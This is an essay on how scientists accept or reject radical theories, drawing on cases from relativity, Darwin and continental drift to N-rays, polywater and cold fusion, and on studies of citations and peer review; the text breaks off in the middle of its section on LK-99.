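Some of the opposition in Germany was also nationalist and antisemitic. Einstein was Jewish, a pacifist and a democrat, and after 1919 he was suddenly famous. On 24 August 1920 Paul Weyland, a right-wing agitator, denounced him as a fraud in the Berlin Philharmonic's large hall, which held more than 1,600 people. Ernst Gehrcke, an experimental physicist, spoke after him and called relativity "mass hypnosis". *Reactionaries and Einstein's Fame* (van Dongen, 2007) cites newspaper reports that people sold swastika pins and handed out antisemitic pamphlets at the meeting. Weyland claimed to represent a society of German scientists, but he was probably its only member. He had announced twenty lectures, but the series collapsed after a second evening.

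Einstein considered leaving Germany. Laue, Planck and other leading colleagues defended him in the newspapers or urged him to stay. On 23 September he debated Lenard at a scientific meeting in Bad Nauheim, before five or six hundred people. They argued for only about fifteen minutes, mostly about physics, but both left deeply upset. Lenard later became a leader of *Deutsche Physik*, a racist movement that flourished under the Nazis.

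Wazeck thinks politics was a secondary motive for Einstein's opponents, whereas Einstein thought it was the main one. Van Dongen finds her analysis compelling but thinks she too readily believes some opponents' claims to have been unpolitical. The dates suggest that politics mattered but was not the only motive. Gehrcke had been publishing objections since 1911, when Einstein was hardly known to the public, so the politics of 1920 cannot explain why he first objected, though it helps explain why his objections filled a concert hall. The campaign helped delay Einstein's 1921 Nobel Prize, which he received for his work on the photoelectric effect, but it did not turn most German physicists against relativity.

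### Why relativity won sooner than Copernicus's theory

German theorists took about six years to accept special relativity, and most astronomers took about fifteen to accept general relativity. It took at least 130 years for most leading astronomers to accept that the Earth moves.

Relativity was accepted faster than Copernicus's theory largely because it had more of the necessary physics and mathematics from the start. Copernicus's theory had no workable physics for a moving Earth until Newton supplied one 144 years later, and most of the remaining doubts then faded within about fifteen years. Special relativity came with equations that physicists already knew from Lorentz, and general relativity used a geometry of curved spaces that mathematicians had developed in the nineteenth century.

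Better instruments also helped. Stellar parallax had been far too small for Tycho's instruments, but telescopes in Einstein's day could detect the shift he predicted in stars' apparent positions. Dyson remarked in 1921 that these shifts were ten times as large as those astronomers dealt with in measuring parallax. Because astronomers had long searched for evidence of the Earth's motion, they had the skills to test Einstein's prediction within four years.

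Einstein also had far more colleagues who could judge his work, and journals that reached them quickly. The handful of convinced Copernicans in 1600 lived in different parts of Europe. Lorentz published his equations in 1904, and Giacomini notes that Wien discussed them in print by July of that year. During the First World War, British scientists could hardly get German journals, and Eddington learned of general relativity only because Willem de Sitter, an astronomer in the neutral Netherlands, sent him the papers.

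Authorities sometimes interfered with the acceptance of both Copernicus's theory and Einstein's, but less effectively with Einstein's. Catholic astronomers could not openly support Copernicus after 1616. In the 1920s and 1930s, Marxist philosophers in the Soviet Union attacked relativity and discouraged work on relativistic cosmology. Many Soviet physicists accepted the theory anyway, and physicists abroad could ignore the dispute.

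The general theory's quick success was also rather shallow. From the late 1920s to the 1950s few physicists worked on it, because quantum mechanics offered more to do and there were no convincing new tests. By 1942 most astronomers had accepted the theory for more than a decade. Yet that year Peter Bergmann, a former assistant of Einstein's, wrote in a textbook on relativity that for two of the theory's three tests the predicted effect was only slightly larger than the experimental error.

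## Do other accepted theories show the same pattern?

Historians know the stories of Copernicus and Einstein well partly because they are dramatic. A fairer test needs a list of theories that was not compiled to illustrate resistance. Brush and Segal (2015) come close to providing one in *Making 20th Century Science*. They wanted to know whether scientists accept a theory for predicting new facts or for explaining old ones, so they followed theories in physics, chemistry, cosmology and biology from proposal to acceptance.

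### Twelve theories from one book

The first twelve theories in the table come from their book, and all of them are still part of science today, at least as good approximations. The entries are rough readings of the standard histories, not scores that Brush assigned. The last three rows are famous cases from elsewhere, and the counts below exclude them.

| Theory | Early difficulty | Specialists' first reaction | Years to wide acceptance |
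|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection (1859) | The Earth seemed too young | Most accepted evolution but doubted selection | About 80 |
| Benzene ring (1865) | Chemists found too few varieties of some compounds | Many used it; some proposed other shapes | 10–15 |
| Periodic law (1869) | Tellurium and iodine were in the wrong order by weight | Little interest at first | 15–20 |
| Light quanta (1905) | Interference showed that light is a wave | Nearly all rejected them | About 20 |
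| Special relativity (1905) | Kaufmann's electron measurements | Planck and a few others took it up | 6 |
| General relativity (1915) | No redshift in sunlight | Few supporters before 1919 | 15 |
| Chromosome theory of heredity (1915) | None serious, but most evidence came from fruit flies | Quick support in the United States, less in Britain | 5–10 |
| Quantum mechanics (1925) | None serious | Rapid adoption | 2 |
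| Positron (1931) | None serious, but nobody had seen one | Bohr and Wolfgang Pauli had doubts | 2 |
| Big Bang (1931) | The universe seemed younger than the Earth | Divided | About 35 |
| Molecular orbitals in benzene (1931) | None serious, but the calculations were crude | Most chemists preferred another method | 30 or more |
| Yukawa's theory of nuclear forces (1935) | The particle that seemed to fit it hardly affected nuclei | Little interest until 1937 | About 12 |
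| *X-rays (1895)* | None serious | Rapid replication | Under 1 |
| *Continental drift (1912)* | The proposed forces were far too weak | Most rejected it | About 55 |
| *DNA double helix (1953)* | The strands seemed hard to untwist | Mostly favourable | About 5 |

Eight of the twelve theories faced an apparent empirical difficulty, and the Big Bang's was one of the worst. In an expanding universe, a galaxy's distance divided by its speed gives roughly the time since the expansion began. Edwin Hubble's figures from around 1930 put the speed of a galaxy 3.1 × 10¹⁹ kilometres away at about 500 kilometres a second. That made the universe about 6.2 × 10¹⁶ seconds, or two billion years, old, but by the 1940s radioactive dating had put the Earth's age at more than three billion years. Walter Baade began to show in 1952 that Hubble had greatly underestimated the distances to galaxies.

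Hideki Yukawa's theory seemed to conflict with experiment because physicists misidentified a particle. He predicted in 1935 that an unknown particle carries the force that holds the nucleus together, and in 1937 physicists found one of about the right mass in cosmic rays. Experiments in the 1940s showed that it hardly interacts with nuclei. It was a different particle, now called the muon, and Cecil Powell's group found the one Yukawa had predicted in 1947.

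Mendeleev had to put tellurium before iodine to keep each with the elements it resembles, although tellurium is slightly heavier. He thought chemists had weighed it wrongly, but their figure was correct. The order of the elements depends on the electric charge of the nucleus, which Henry Moseley worked out from X-ray measurements in 1913.

A correct theory can face a difficulty like these without looking worse than its rivals. In six of the eight cases, a rival fitted the awkward observation better. Abraham's theory of the electron fitted Kaufmann's measurements, for example, and the steady-state theory of 1948, in which the universe has no beginning, was consistent with the Earth's age. On all the evidence of the time, though, the rival was clearly ahead only in the case of light quanta, because the wave theory explained interference, diffraction and much else. General relativity, for example,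 failed the redshift test for years, but Newton's theory had been failing to explain Mercury's motion for much longer.

Specialists accepted four of the theories within ten years, five in roughly ten to twenty, and three more slowly. Brush offers a partial explanation. He compared the two stages of relativity with the two stages of quantum theory and found that physicists generally agreed sooner on a theory that explained known puzzles than on one that made new predictions. Rivals had already tried to explain the old facts and failed, which is also why Mercury's orbit was more persuasive than the bending of starlight. Atomic physicists accepted quantum mechanics before anyone had confirmed any of its new predictions. Four episodes are too few to establish a rule, and the slow acceptance of molecular orbitals, which explained facts that chemists already knew, doesn't fit the pattern well.

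The dates in the table are easy to dispute. If the Big Bang theory began with George Gamow's version of 1948 instead of Georges Lemaître's of 1931, the delay shrinks from about 35 years to about 20. Counting from 1902 and 1903, when Walter Sutton and Theodor Boveri connected chromosomes with heredity, would more than double the delay for the chromosome theory. The entries for early difficulties are also weak, because historians search harder for objections to famous theories, and "none serious" may sometimes mean that nobody has looked. The list also leans heavily towards physics and chemistry. It shows that correct theories vary a great deal, but it can't be used to measure exactly how often they run into trouble.

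### Two quick successes

Wilhelm Röntgen announced X-rays at the end of December 1895, and within weeks physicists in several countries were making their own. Most laboratories already had the vacuum tube they needed, and a photograph of the bones in a living hand was hard to dispute. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn reports that Lord Kelvin, the most eminent physicist in Britain, at first pronounced the rays an elaborate hoax, but if he did, it didn't stop other physicists from accepting them. But Röntgen had discovered a phenomenon, not a theory to explain it, and physicists disagreed about what the rays were until 1912, when Laue and his colleagues showed that crystals diffract them as waves.

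Biologists accepted James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 theory of the double helix in about five years. In their model, DNA has two strands, each of which determines the sequence of the other, so a cell could copy the molecule by separating the strands and building a new partner for each. Max Delbrück, a leading geneticist, doubted that such long strands could untwist and suggested that they break and rejoin during copying.

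In 1958 Matthew Meselson and Franklin Stahl tested these ideas. They grew bacteria on a heavy form of nitrogen until all their DNA was heavy, then moved them to ordinary nitrogen. If each new molecule keeps one old strand, all the DNA should have an intermediate weight after one generation, and half should be intermediate and half light after two. If the old strands break up and scatter, all the DNA should get lighter together. Meselson and Stahl found that half the DNA was intermediate and half was light after two generations. Biologists could settle the matter quickly because bacteria divide in less than an hour and the test needed only laboratory equipment.

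### Kelvin's young Earth

Darwin's theory took much longer to be accepted, in part because physicists seemed to have proved that the Earth was too young for it. In *On the Origin of Species* (1859), Darwin estimated how long the sea had taken to wear away the Weald, a region of southern England. He assumed that the sea cuts back a 500-foot cliff by one inch a century. At that rate, it would take about 139 million years to cut a cliff of that height back across the Weald's 22 miles. The lost rock had been about 1,100 feet thick, 2.2 times the height of the cliff, so the total came to about 307 million years. Critics attacked the figure, and Darwin soon withdrew it. In the American edition, quoted by the Darwin Correspondence Project, he admitted that he had been "rash and unguarded in the calculation".

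Kelvin, then still William Thomson, published a much better calculation in the 1860s. Mines get hotter with depth, so heat must be flowing out of the Earth. He assumed that the Earth had begun as hot as molten rock, had solidified, and had been cooling by conduction ever since. As such a body cools, the temperature rises less and less steeply with depth. If *T* is the starting temperature, *G* the rise in temperature per metre of depth and *κ* a measure of how readily heat spreads through rock, the time since cooling began is

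*t* = *T*² / (π*κG*²).

Kelvin's values, in modern units, were about 3,900°C for *T*, 0.0365°C per metre for *G* and 37 square metres a year for *κ*. The result is 15.2 million divided by 0.155, or 98 million years. He knew the values were uncertain, so he gave a range of 20 to 400 million years. By 1897 he had narrowed it to 20–40 million.

A separate calculation also gave the Sun a short life. The most powerful source of heat physicists knew of was gravity, which releases energy as the Sun contracts. That energy could have kept the Sun shining at its present brightness for only about 30 million years. The two estimates relied on different assumptions, so their rough agreement made each more convincing.

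A short timescale was a greater problem for natural selection than for evolution in general. According to Scientific American, many scientists of the time, including Kelvin, believed that a higher power guided evolution. A guided process could be fairly quick, but natural selection depended on useful variations arising by chance, which would take longer. A younger Earth therefore made natural selection a less likely explanation.

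Darwin took the problem seriously but did not give in. "I cannot think how you can attach so much weight to the physicists," he told the botanist Joseph Hooker. In the last edition of the *Origin*, he replied that nobody knew how fast species change, and that physicists might not know enough about the Earth's interior to calculate its age. Both replies were good. Kelvin had calculated an age for the Earth, but he had no way to calculate how much time selection needs.

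Darwin's doubt about the Earth's interior also proved correct. In 1895 John Perry, a former assistant of Kelvin's, pointed out that the formula works only if heat spreads as slowly deep in the Earth as it does near the surface. If the interior is partly fluid, moving material carries heat upwards and keeps the outer layers warm much longer. Perry showed that the Earth could then be two or three billion years old. Few people took notice, and most accounts say that Kelvin was refuted by radioactivity, which Henri Becquerel discovered in 1896.

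Radioactivity deserves only part of the credit for overturning Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age. It gave geologists a way to date rocks, and in 1911 Arthur Holmes calculated that one was 1.64 billion years old. But in 2007 the geophysicists Philip England, Peter Molnar and Frank Richter showed that adding radioactive heat to Kelvin's calculation would hardly have changed his answer. In 100 million years, conduction draws heat only from the outermost hundred kilometres or so, and the radioactive elements there produce too little to matter. For the Earth, Kelvin lacked Perry's premise that heat moves more easily through the deep interior than near the surface. For the Sun, he lacked nuclear fusion, which Hans Bethe worked out in detail in 1939.

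A scientist in 1870 should have counted Kelvin's argument as serious evidence against the slow pace Darwin had assumed, and as weaker evidence against natural selection itself. Kelvin's argument also cannot explain the whole 80-year delay. By 1911 estimates of the Earth's age allowed ample time for evolution, but many biologists still doubted selection until the 1930s. Darwin also had no sound theory of heredity. He and his contemporaries generally thought that offspring blend their parents' traits, which would halve a rare improvement in every generation. Mendel's discovery that traits pass on in discrete units removed this objection, but Ronald Fisher, J. B. S. Haldane and Sewall Wright did not work out the mathematics until about 1930.

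### Continental drift

In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and since moved apart. The coasts of Africa and South America fit together, and geologists had found the same fossil reptile, *Mesosaurus*, on both sides of the South Atlantic. Ancient glaciers had left traces in India, Africa and Australia that made more sense if those lands had once lain together near the South Pole.

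Most geologists who accepted the fossil evidence explained it by land bridges that had sunk into the ocean. This explanation had its own serious flaw, because land bridges made of continental rock would have been too light to sink into the denser rock of the ocean floor.

Wegener struggled to find a force that could move a continent. He suggested that the Earth's rotation pushes the continents towards the equator, and that the tidal pull of the Sun and Moon drags them west. The Cambridge geophysicist Harold Jeffreys showed in 1924 that both forces are far too weak. A tidal force strong enough to move continents would have stopped the Earth's rotation within about a year. Wegener also thought that continents plough through the ocean floor, which is too strong to let them pass.

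His direct evidence was wrong too. He compared measurements of Greenland's longitude from different expeditions and concluded that it was moving away from Europe by roughly 30 metres a year. The real figure is about 2 centimetres. Like Tycho with the parallax of Mars, he had found an effect that the instruments could not have detected.

Geologists discussed drift at a symposium in New York in 1926, and most speakers were hostile. Opinion was more favourable in the southern hemisphere, where the South African geologist Alexander du Toit collected further matches between rocks on opposite sides of the Atlantic. In the late 1920s Holmes suggested a better mechanism, that hot rock slowly circulates beneath the crust and carries the continents along. He had no way to test the idea, and few geologists pursued it.

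New evidence began to arrive in the 1950s. Rocks record the direction of the Earth's magnetic field when they form, which shows where the magnetic pole appeared to be at the time. British physicists found that European and North American rocks gave different tracks for the pole, which roughly coincide if the Atlantic was once closed.

The ocean floor provided the decisive test. In 1962 the American geologist Harry Hess proposed that new floor forms at ridges in mid-ocean and spreads outwards. The Earth's magnetic field has reversed direction many times, so Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews reasoned in 1963 that a spreading floor should carry stripes of alternating magnetism, matching on the two sides of the ridge. Geologists could predict how wide the stripes should be, because they had dated the reversals from lava on land. The latest occurred about 700,000 years ago by the dating of the time.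 If the floor moves 4.5 centimetres a year away from the ridge, the edge of the central stripe should lie

0.045 metres × 700,000 = 31,500 metres,

or about 31 kilometres, from the ridge on each side. In 1966 researchers published measurements from a ship in the South Pacific that showed stripes in the right proportions and almost perfectly symmetrical. The next year the seismologist Lynn Sykes showed that earthquakes on the faults between sections of ridge slip in the direction that a spreading floor requires. By about 1970 most geologists had accepted plate tectonics, in which continents ride on large moving plates that also include ocean floor.

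Kelvin's objection to Darwin depended on a mistaken premise, but Jeffreys's objection to Wegener was correct. The forces Wegener proposed cannot move continents, and continents do not plough through the ocean floor. Geologists in the 1920s were right to reject his mechanism and had reason not to accept drift as established. They had less reason to give up on drift, because the matching fossils and rocks still needed an explanation, and the rival explanation, sunken land bridges, was no more physically plausible. Geologists had also accepted ice ages long before anyone knew what caused them, so the lack of a mechanism did not have to rule out drift.

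The 55-year delay also gives a misleading impression of how geologists responded to evidence. For most of that time, nobody could survey the magnetism of the ocean floor. Once such surveys were possible, the specialists changed their minds in less than a decade.

### Do opponents have to die first?

Planck wrote in his autobiography that "a new scientific truth does not triumph by convincing its opponents", but because they eventually die and a new generation grows up with the idea. He was recalling his early struggles over thermodynamics. In *Planck's Cynical View of Scientific Change*, the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier considers the remark, which is often quoted as a law of science, too bleak. The results of direct tests mostly contradict it.

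David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested Planck's claim that new theories win acceptance as their opponents die, using the reception of evolution in Britain. Their 1978 study followed the written opinions of 78 scientists from 1859 to 1869, according to Hektoen International. Among the majority who accepted evolution in that period, age made no difference to how soon they did so. The few who still rejected it after 1869 were almost ten years older on average. Planck was therefore partly right about the last holdouts, but a decade is too short for deaths to explain why most of the others accepted evolution. Hektoen International also reports a study in which older geologists accepted plate tectonics earlier than younger ones.

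Relativity fits Planck's remark better, since younger scientists in Frank Sulloway's data were clearly more likely to support the theory. But there were many exceptions, including Planck himself, who took it up in his late forties.

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied what happens to a field when its leading figure dies. They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They used keywords and the wording of abstracts to define the 3,076 small subfields in which these scientists had worked, then compared them with 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientists had not died.

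After a scientist died, the number of papers by former collaborators fell by 20.7 per cent relative to the comparison subfields. Papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 per cent, and within five years this increase had offset the loss. The additional papers were also unusually influential. The number of non-collaborators' papers in the top one per cent by citations rose by about 38 per cent, while the number in the bottom quarter did not increase. Most of the new authors had published little or nothing in the subfield before.

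Few of the 452 eminent scientists were in a position to keep outsiders away by controlling money or journals. In the five years before their deaths, only three had sat on the panels that judge grant applications to the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder, and three others had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders stayed away because they preferred not to challenge a dominant figure.

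This is good evidence that a leading scientist can affect who works on a subject and which ideas they draw on. It does not show that correct theories are accepted only after their opponents die, because the newcomers mostly did not overturn what the field believed, and the study did not test whether the dead scientists had been wrong about anything. Azoulay and colleagues also point out that earlier tests had given little support to the idea that established scientists are slower to accept revolutionary theories.

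### Papers that were recognised late

Citation records allow researchers to look for neglect across the whole of science. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, calculated a "beauty coefficient" for more than 22 million papers. Suppose a paper receives *c* citations in a given year. Draw a straight line from its citations in the year of publication to its citations in its best year, and let *ℓ* be the height of the line in the given year. The coefficient is

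*B* = the sum, over all years up to the best one, of (*ℓ* − *c*) / max(1, *c*).

A paper whose citations grow steadily follows the line and scores 0. A paper that receives no citations for ten years and then 10 in the next year scores 0 + 1 + 2 + … + 9, or 45. The highest score, 11,600, went to a 1906 paper by the chemist Herbert Freundlich on how solids take up substances from solution. It began to receive many citations only in 2002.

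Estimates of how common late recognition is depend on how it is defined. *Identifying "hot papers" and papers with "delayed recognition" in large-scale datasets* summarises an earlier study by Wolfgang Glänzel and Eugene Garfield, which set fixed limits for early neglect and later success and found only 1.3 such papers in every 10,000. Ke and colleagues found no natural boundary between neglected papers and ordinary ones. Most papers score low for delayed recognition, a few score extremely high, and others fall at every level in between. They conclude that late recognition is not exceptional, which is fair as a description of the whole scale, but extreme cases are still rare.

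Most of the fifteen highest-scoring papers have little in common with the theories of Copernicus or Wegener. One, published in 1958, gives a recipe for graphite oxide that suddenly became useful around 2007, when many laboratories were working on graphene. Another, from 1901, gives Karl Pearson's method for fitting lines and planes to data, which became popular once researchers had computers. Nobody had rejected these papers as false. Interest in them grew only when other people needed them, often in other fields. For about 80 per cent of the thousand highest-scoring papers, at least three-quarters of the citations came from outside the paper's own discipline.

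Of the papers on the list, one that Einstein published with Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen in 1935 looks most like a disputed theory. They argued that quantum mechanics describes reality incompletely, because otherwise a measurement in one place could affect a distant particle. Citations of the paper rose sharply in the 1990s, but by then experiments had ruled out the kind of complete, purely local description they wanted. Physicists cite the paper because it identified something important, not because its conclusion proved right.

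*Delayed Recognition*, a study of which papers researchers cite together, lists eight proposed reasons for neglect. One is conflict with existing theory and data. Others include poor writing, too little promotion, the author's low standing and the volume of published research. A high beauty coefficient doesn't show which of these was responsible, so citation studies provide little evidence of how often scientists mistake a correct theory for a false one.

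### What journals turn away

In 1963 the Canadian geophysicist Lawrence Morley had the same idea about magnetic stripes as Vine and Matthews. Two journals rejected his paper, and one reviewer thought it better suited to a cocktail party. Such stories are easy to collect, but researchers can't tell how typical they are without knowing what happened to all the papers a journal rejected.

Siler, Lee and Bero (2015), in *Measuring the Effectiveness of Scientific Gatekeeping*, managed this for 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals. The journals accepted 62. The researchers traced 808 that were eventually published and counted their citations. On the whole, the editors and reviewers judged well. Papers that reviewers had scored higher later received more citations, even among those the journals rejected, and papers that editors rejected without review received fewer than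 those they sent to reviewers. But the journals had rejected the fourteen most cited papers, twelve of them without review.

This result suggests that editors did no better than chance at spotting the most cited papers, but it doesn't show that they were especially hostile to outstanding work. The journals accepted 62 of the 808 manuscripts, or about 8 per cent. If they had picked papers at random, each of the top fourteen would have had a 92 per cent chance of rejection, and the chance of all fourteen being rejected would have been 0.92 to the power of 14, or roughly one in three. Rejection without review was also usual, since it happened at least once to about 77 per cent of all the manuscripts.

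Citations are a rough measure even of importance. Fiona Godlee, who edited one of the three journals, said that an excellent paper might fall outside a journal's subject. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* (2018) adds that papers in prominent journals attract citations partly because of where they appear, so accepted and rejected papers are hard to compare. Studying rejected papers separately avoids much of this problem. Clancy reports in *What does peer review know?* that David Card and Stefano DellaVigna did this in economics, and again found that rejected papers with better reviews later received more citations.

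The largest recent study, *Editorial and peer review dynamics at elite general science journals* (Zhang, LaBerge and colleagues, 2026), analysed more than 110,000 submissions made over five years to *Science* and *Science Advances*, two of the most selective general journals. According to the University of Vermont, editors rejected about 80 per cent of the submissions to *Science*, and over 70 per cent of those to *Science Advances*, before any reviewer saw them. Papers from prestigious institutions and large teams did better, and those from authors based in China did worse. These differences were generally larger in the editors' first screening than in peer review.

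When it announced the results, CU Boulder (2026) asked whether important discoveries go unnoticed because their authors lack such advantages. The study did not measure how new or how good the papers were, so its results cannot show whether this happens. Zhang and Cooley make the same point when they present the data. They suggest that journals run randomised experiments, for example with double-blind review, to separate the effect of bias from differences in the papers.

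*Checkability and the Editorial Gate* (2026) cites a test in which several editors of the same journal independently screened the same submissions and agreed only modestly, mainly because they had different ideas of novelty and interest, so luck plays a large part in a single rejection. But Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demanding peer review is associated with higher impact in published science*, found that papers whose reviewers demanded more tended to have more influence later. An author who gets tough questions from reviewers therefore has little reason to conclude that the work is bad or that the reviewers are blocking it.

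### Usually, often or sometimes?

Twelve theories are too few to establish that correct theories "usually" conflict with some evidence at first, so "often" is a safer word. Even if Brush had drawn the twelve at random, finding difficulties in eight would be consistent with a true proportion anywhere between about 35 and 90 per cent.

The evidence shows at most that the stronger versions of the claim are sometimes true. Most specialists clearly rejected only two of the twelve theories, natural selection and light quanta, and only three took much more than twenty years to win general acceptance. The studies of citations and journals don't justify raising these estimates, because they measure attention and editors' choices, not whether anyone thought a correct theory was false.

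## How often were radical proposals with the same difficulties wrong?

Eight of the twelve accepted theories conflicted with some observation when they were new. Early conflict would count in a proposal's favour only if correct proposals conflicted with observations more often than incorrect ones, and we can't tell that from a list of correct theories.

### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose that 1 radical proposal in 100 is correct, that 60 per cent of the correct ones conflict with the evidence at first, and that 95 per cent of the incorrect ones do. Out of 10,000 proposals, 100 are correct and 60 of those run into a conflict. The other 9,900 are incorrect, and 9,405 of those run into one. The chance that a proposal in conflict with the evidence is correct is therefore

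60 / (60 + 9,405) = 0.6 per cent.

Of the proposals that fit the evidence, 40 are correct and 495 are not, so the chance for one of these is

40 / (40 + 495) = 7.5 per cent.

In this example, most correct proposals look wrong at first, but a proposal that looks wrong is about one-twelfth as likely to be correct as one that doesn't.

More generally, let *b* be the base rate, *p* the share of correct proposals that conflict with the evidence, and *q* the share of incorrect proposals that do. The chance that a proposal in conflict is correct is

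*bp* / [*bp* + (1 − *b*)*q*].

The table shows how the answer changes with the three numbers.

| Base rate (*b*) | Correct ones in conflict (*p*) | Incorrect ones in conflict (*q*) | Chance of being correct, if in conflict | Chance of being correct, if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | 95% | 0.6% | 7.5% |
| 0.1% | 60% | 95% | 0.06% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 60% | 95% | 6.6% | 47% |
| 1% | 90% | 95% | 0.9% | 2.0% |
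| 1% | 60% | 60% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 60% | 40% | 1.5% | 0.7% |

The base rate affects the answer most. Raising *p* from 60 to 90 per cent hardly changes the probability that a proposal in conflict is correct, so showing that nearly every correct theory conflicted with the evidence at first would do little to defend such a proposal. A conflict makes a proposal more likely to be correct only in the last row, where incorrect proposals fit the early evidence better than correct ones. That can happen because people can design a wrong theory around the known facts. Tycho's system fitted the observed motions of the planets well, and Abraham's rigid electron fitted Kaufmann's measurements better than Einstein's theory did.

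Histories of accepted theories give a rough value for *p* but none for *b* or *q*. Estimating those would require a list of radical proposals drawn up before anyone knew which were correct. Studies of rejected journal manuscripts come closest, but they counted citations and did not check whether the claims were true. The base rate also depends on which proposals are listed, and it would be tiny if the list included every amateur's attempt to refute Einstein. The figure of 1 in 100 is therefore only illustrative.

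Defenders of correct theories have sometimes blamed the measurements when evidence went against them. Planck suspected Kaufmann's apparatus, and Mendeleev thought chemists had measured tellurium's atomic weight wrongly. People who believed in N-rays, polywater and cold fusion, which are among the best-documented failures, responded to contrary evidence in the same way.

### N-rays

In the spring of 1903 René Blondlot, a respected physicist at the University of Nancy in France, announced a new kind of radiation. He detected these "N-rays" by eye in a dark room, where they seemed to brighten an electric spark or a phosphorescent screen very slightly. The American Physical Society's *September 1904* reports that hundreds of papers followed, mostly by French scientists, while many physicists elsewhere saw nothing. Blondlot's side replied that the critics' eyes were not sensitive enough. This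 was plausible in principle, since, as Ball (2015) points out in *Throwing the book at bad ideas*, Galileo's telescope also took practice to use.

Robert Wood, an American physicist who had failed to see the rays, visited the laboratory in September 1904. He described several tests in a letter to *Nature*, which Hines's *What Ever Happened to n-Rays?* reprints in full. In one test, an aluminium prism supposedly spread the rays into a spectrum, and the experimenters found its bright lines by moving a phosphorescent strip. Wood secretly removed the prism in the dark, and they kept finding the lines in the same places. He also asked them to use the strip to tell which way round he had put the prism. They were wrong all three times and blamed fatigue. That result proves little, since someone guessing would do as badly one time in eight, but nobody could explain how they had found the lines without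 the prism.

Wood's letter appeared about eighteen months after Blondlot's announcement, and within months hardly anyone believed in N-rays, though Blondlot still did. In 1905 a French journal proposed a test that would have settled the matter. Penny (1991) reports in *The Blondlot Bombshell* that Blondlot refused the following year to take part in such "a simplistic experiment".

Jacques Benveniste of the University of Paris made a similar claim, that an allergen still affected white blood cells after he had diluted it until no molecules were likely to remain. In 1988 *Nature* sent a team to his laboratory, and the effect disappeared when the people counting the cells no longer knew which samples were which.

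### Polywater

In 1961 Nikolai Fedyakin, a Soviet chemist, condensed water vapour in hair-thin glass tubes and got an oily liquid 40 per cent denser than water. Boris Deryagin, a much more powerful colleague in Moscow, took over the research and presented it in England in 1966. According to Slate (2013), American chemists found in 1969 that the liquid's infrared spectrum matched none of about 100,000 known substances. They concluded that its water molecules had joined into linked hexagons, and named it polywater. Scientists published nearly 100 papers on it in 1970 alone.

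Denis Rousseau, then a young chemist in California, aimed a laser at polywater and it turned into black char, which water cannot do. In *Case Studies in Pathological Science*, Rousseau (1992) recalls that he then found large amounts of sodium, chlorine and sulfate in his samples. Polywater's supporters agreed that his samples were dirty but said that their own were clean. When a colleague had earlier found fats in 25 of Deryagin's samples, Deryagin had similarly argued that only those 25 were contaminated.

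Rousseau then found a test that did not depend on whose samples were cleaner. If the strange spectrum came from water, it came from vibrating bonds between hydrogen and oxygen. In heavy water, deuterium replaces ordinary hydrogen and has twice the mass. A bond's frequency is proportional to 1/√*μ*, where *μ* is the product of the two atoms' masses divided by their sum. This is 16/17, or 0.94, for hydrogen and oxygen, and 32/18, or 1.78, for deuterium and oxygen, so the frequencies should have fallen by about 27 per cent. Rousseau made polywater from heavy water and found the same spectrum as before. After a game of handball he wrung out his T-shirt and measured the spectrum of the sweat, which closely resembled polywater's.

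He published the comparison in January 1971, about eighteen months after the American paper and five years after Deryagin's talk in England. The American chemists confirmed the contamination within months. Deryagin took longer, but he had conceded by the time *Physics Today* published *Anomalous water* in 1973.

Critics also had a good argument that required no experiment. If polywater was more stable than ordinary water and formed so easily, the world's water should have turned into it long ago.

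### Cold fusion

On 23 March 1989 the electrochemists Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann announced that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature. They had passed an electric current through heavy water, using a palladium electrode that soaks up deuterium. They said the cell gave out, at best, four and a half times as much energy as they put in. Fusion normally requires temperatures of about 100 million degrees, because deuterium nuclei repel one another.

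Physicists could check the claim against the particles that fusion leaves behind. Two deuterium nuclei usually form either helium-3 and a neutron or tritium and a proton, with about equal probability. The first reaction releases 3.27 million electronvolts and the second 4.03 million, so the average is 5.8 × 10⁻¹³ joules. To produce one watt of heat, a cell needs

1 / (5.8 × 10⁻¹³) = 1.7 × 10¹² reactions a second,

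and about half of them should release a neutron. Pons and Fleischmann reported about a billionth of the neutrons that their heat required, according to the Energy Research Advisory Board's *Cold Fusion Research* (1989), a report to the US Department of Energy. Rousseau adds that the full number would have killed everyone in the room. Pons and Fleischmann suggested that most of the heat came from an unknown nuclear process.

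Many laboratories tried the cold fusion experiment and most found nothing. Supporters blamed the size of the electrodes, impurities in them or too weak a current. Because supporters could not produce the effect reliably themselves, they could discount any negative experiment "as merely not working for unknown reasons", as the Board's report acknowledged. Michael Salamon, a physicist at the University of Utah, avoided this problem by testing the cells in Pons's own laboratory. He and his colleagues spent more than five weeks there and detected no fusion products, whether or not a cell was producing heat. Pons replied that they should have searched harder.

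The Los Angeles Times' *Advisers Urge Halting Federal 'Cold Fusion' Research* reported the Department of Energy panel's draft verdict in July 1989, less than four months after cold fusion was announced. The panel's final report in November called the evidence "not persuasive", but granted that some of the observations had not yet been invalidated. A few researchers continued the work, and in 2004 they persuaded the department to review the evidence again. Physics Today's *Cold Fusion Gets Chilly Encore* (2005) reports that the reviewers found the claims no more convincing than before.

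### LK-99

A superconductor carries electricity with no resistance, but every confirmed one needs extreme cold or very high pressure. On 22 July 2023 a team at a small company in Seoul claimed that LK-99, a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen, was a superconductor at normal pressure and at temperatures up to 127°C. The team had seen LK-99's resistance drop tenfold at 104.8°C and had filmed a piece partly floating above a magnet.

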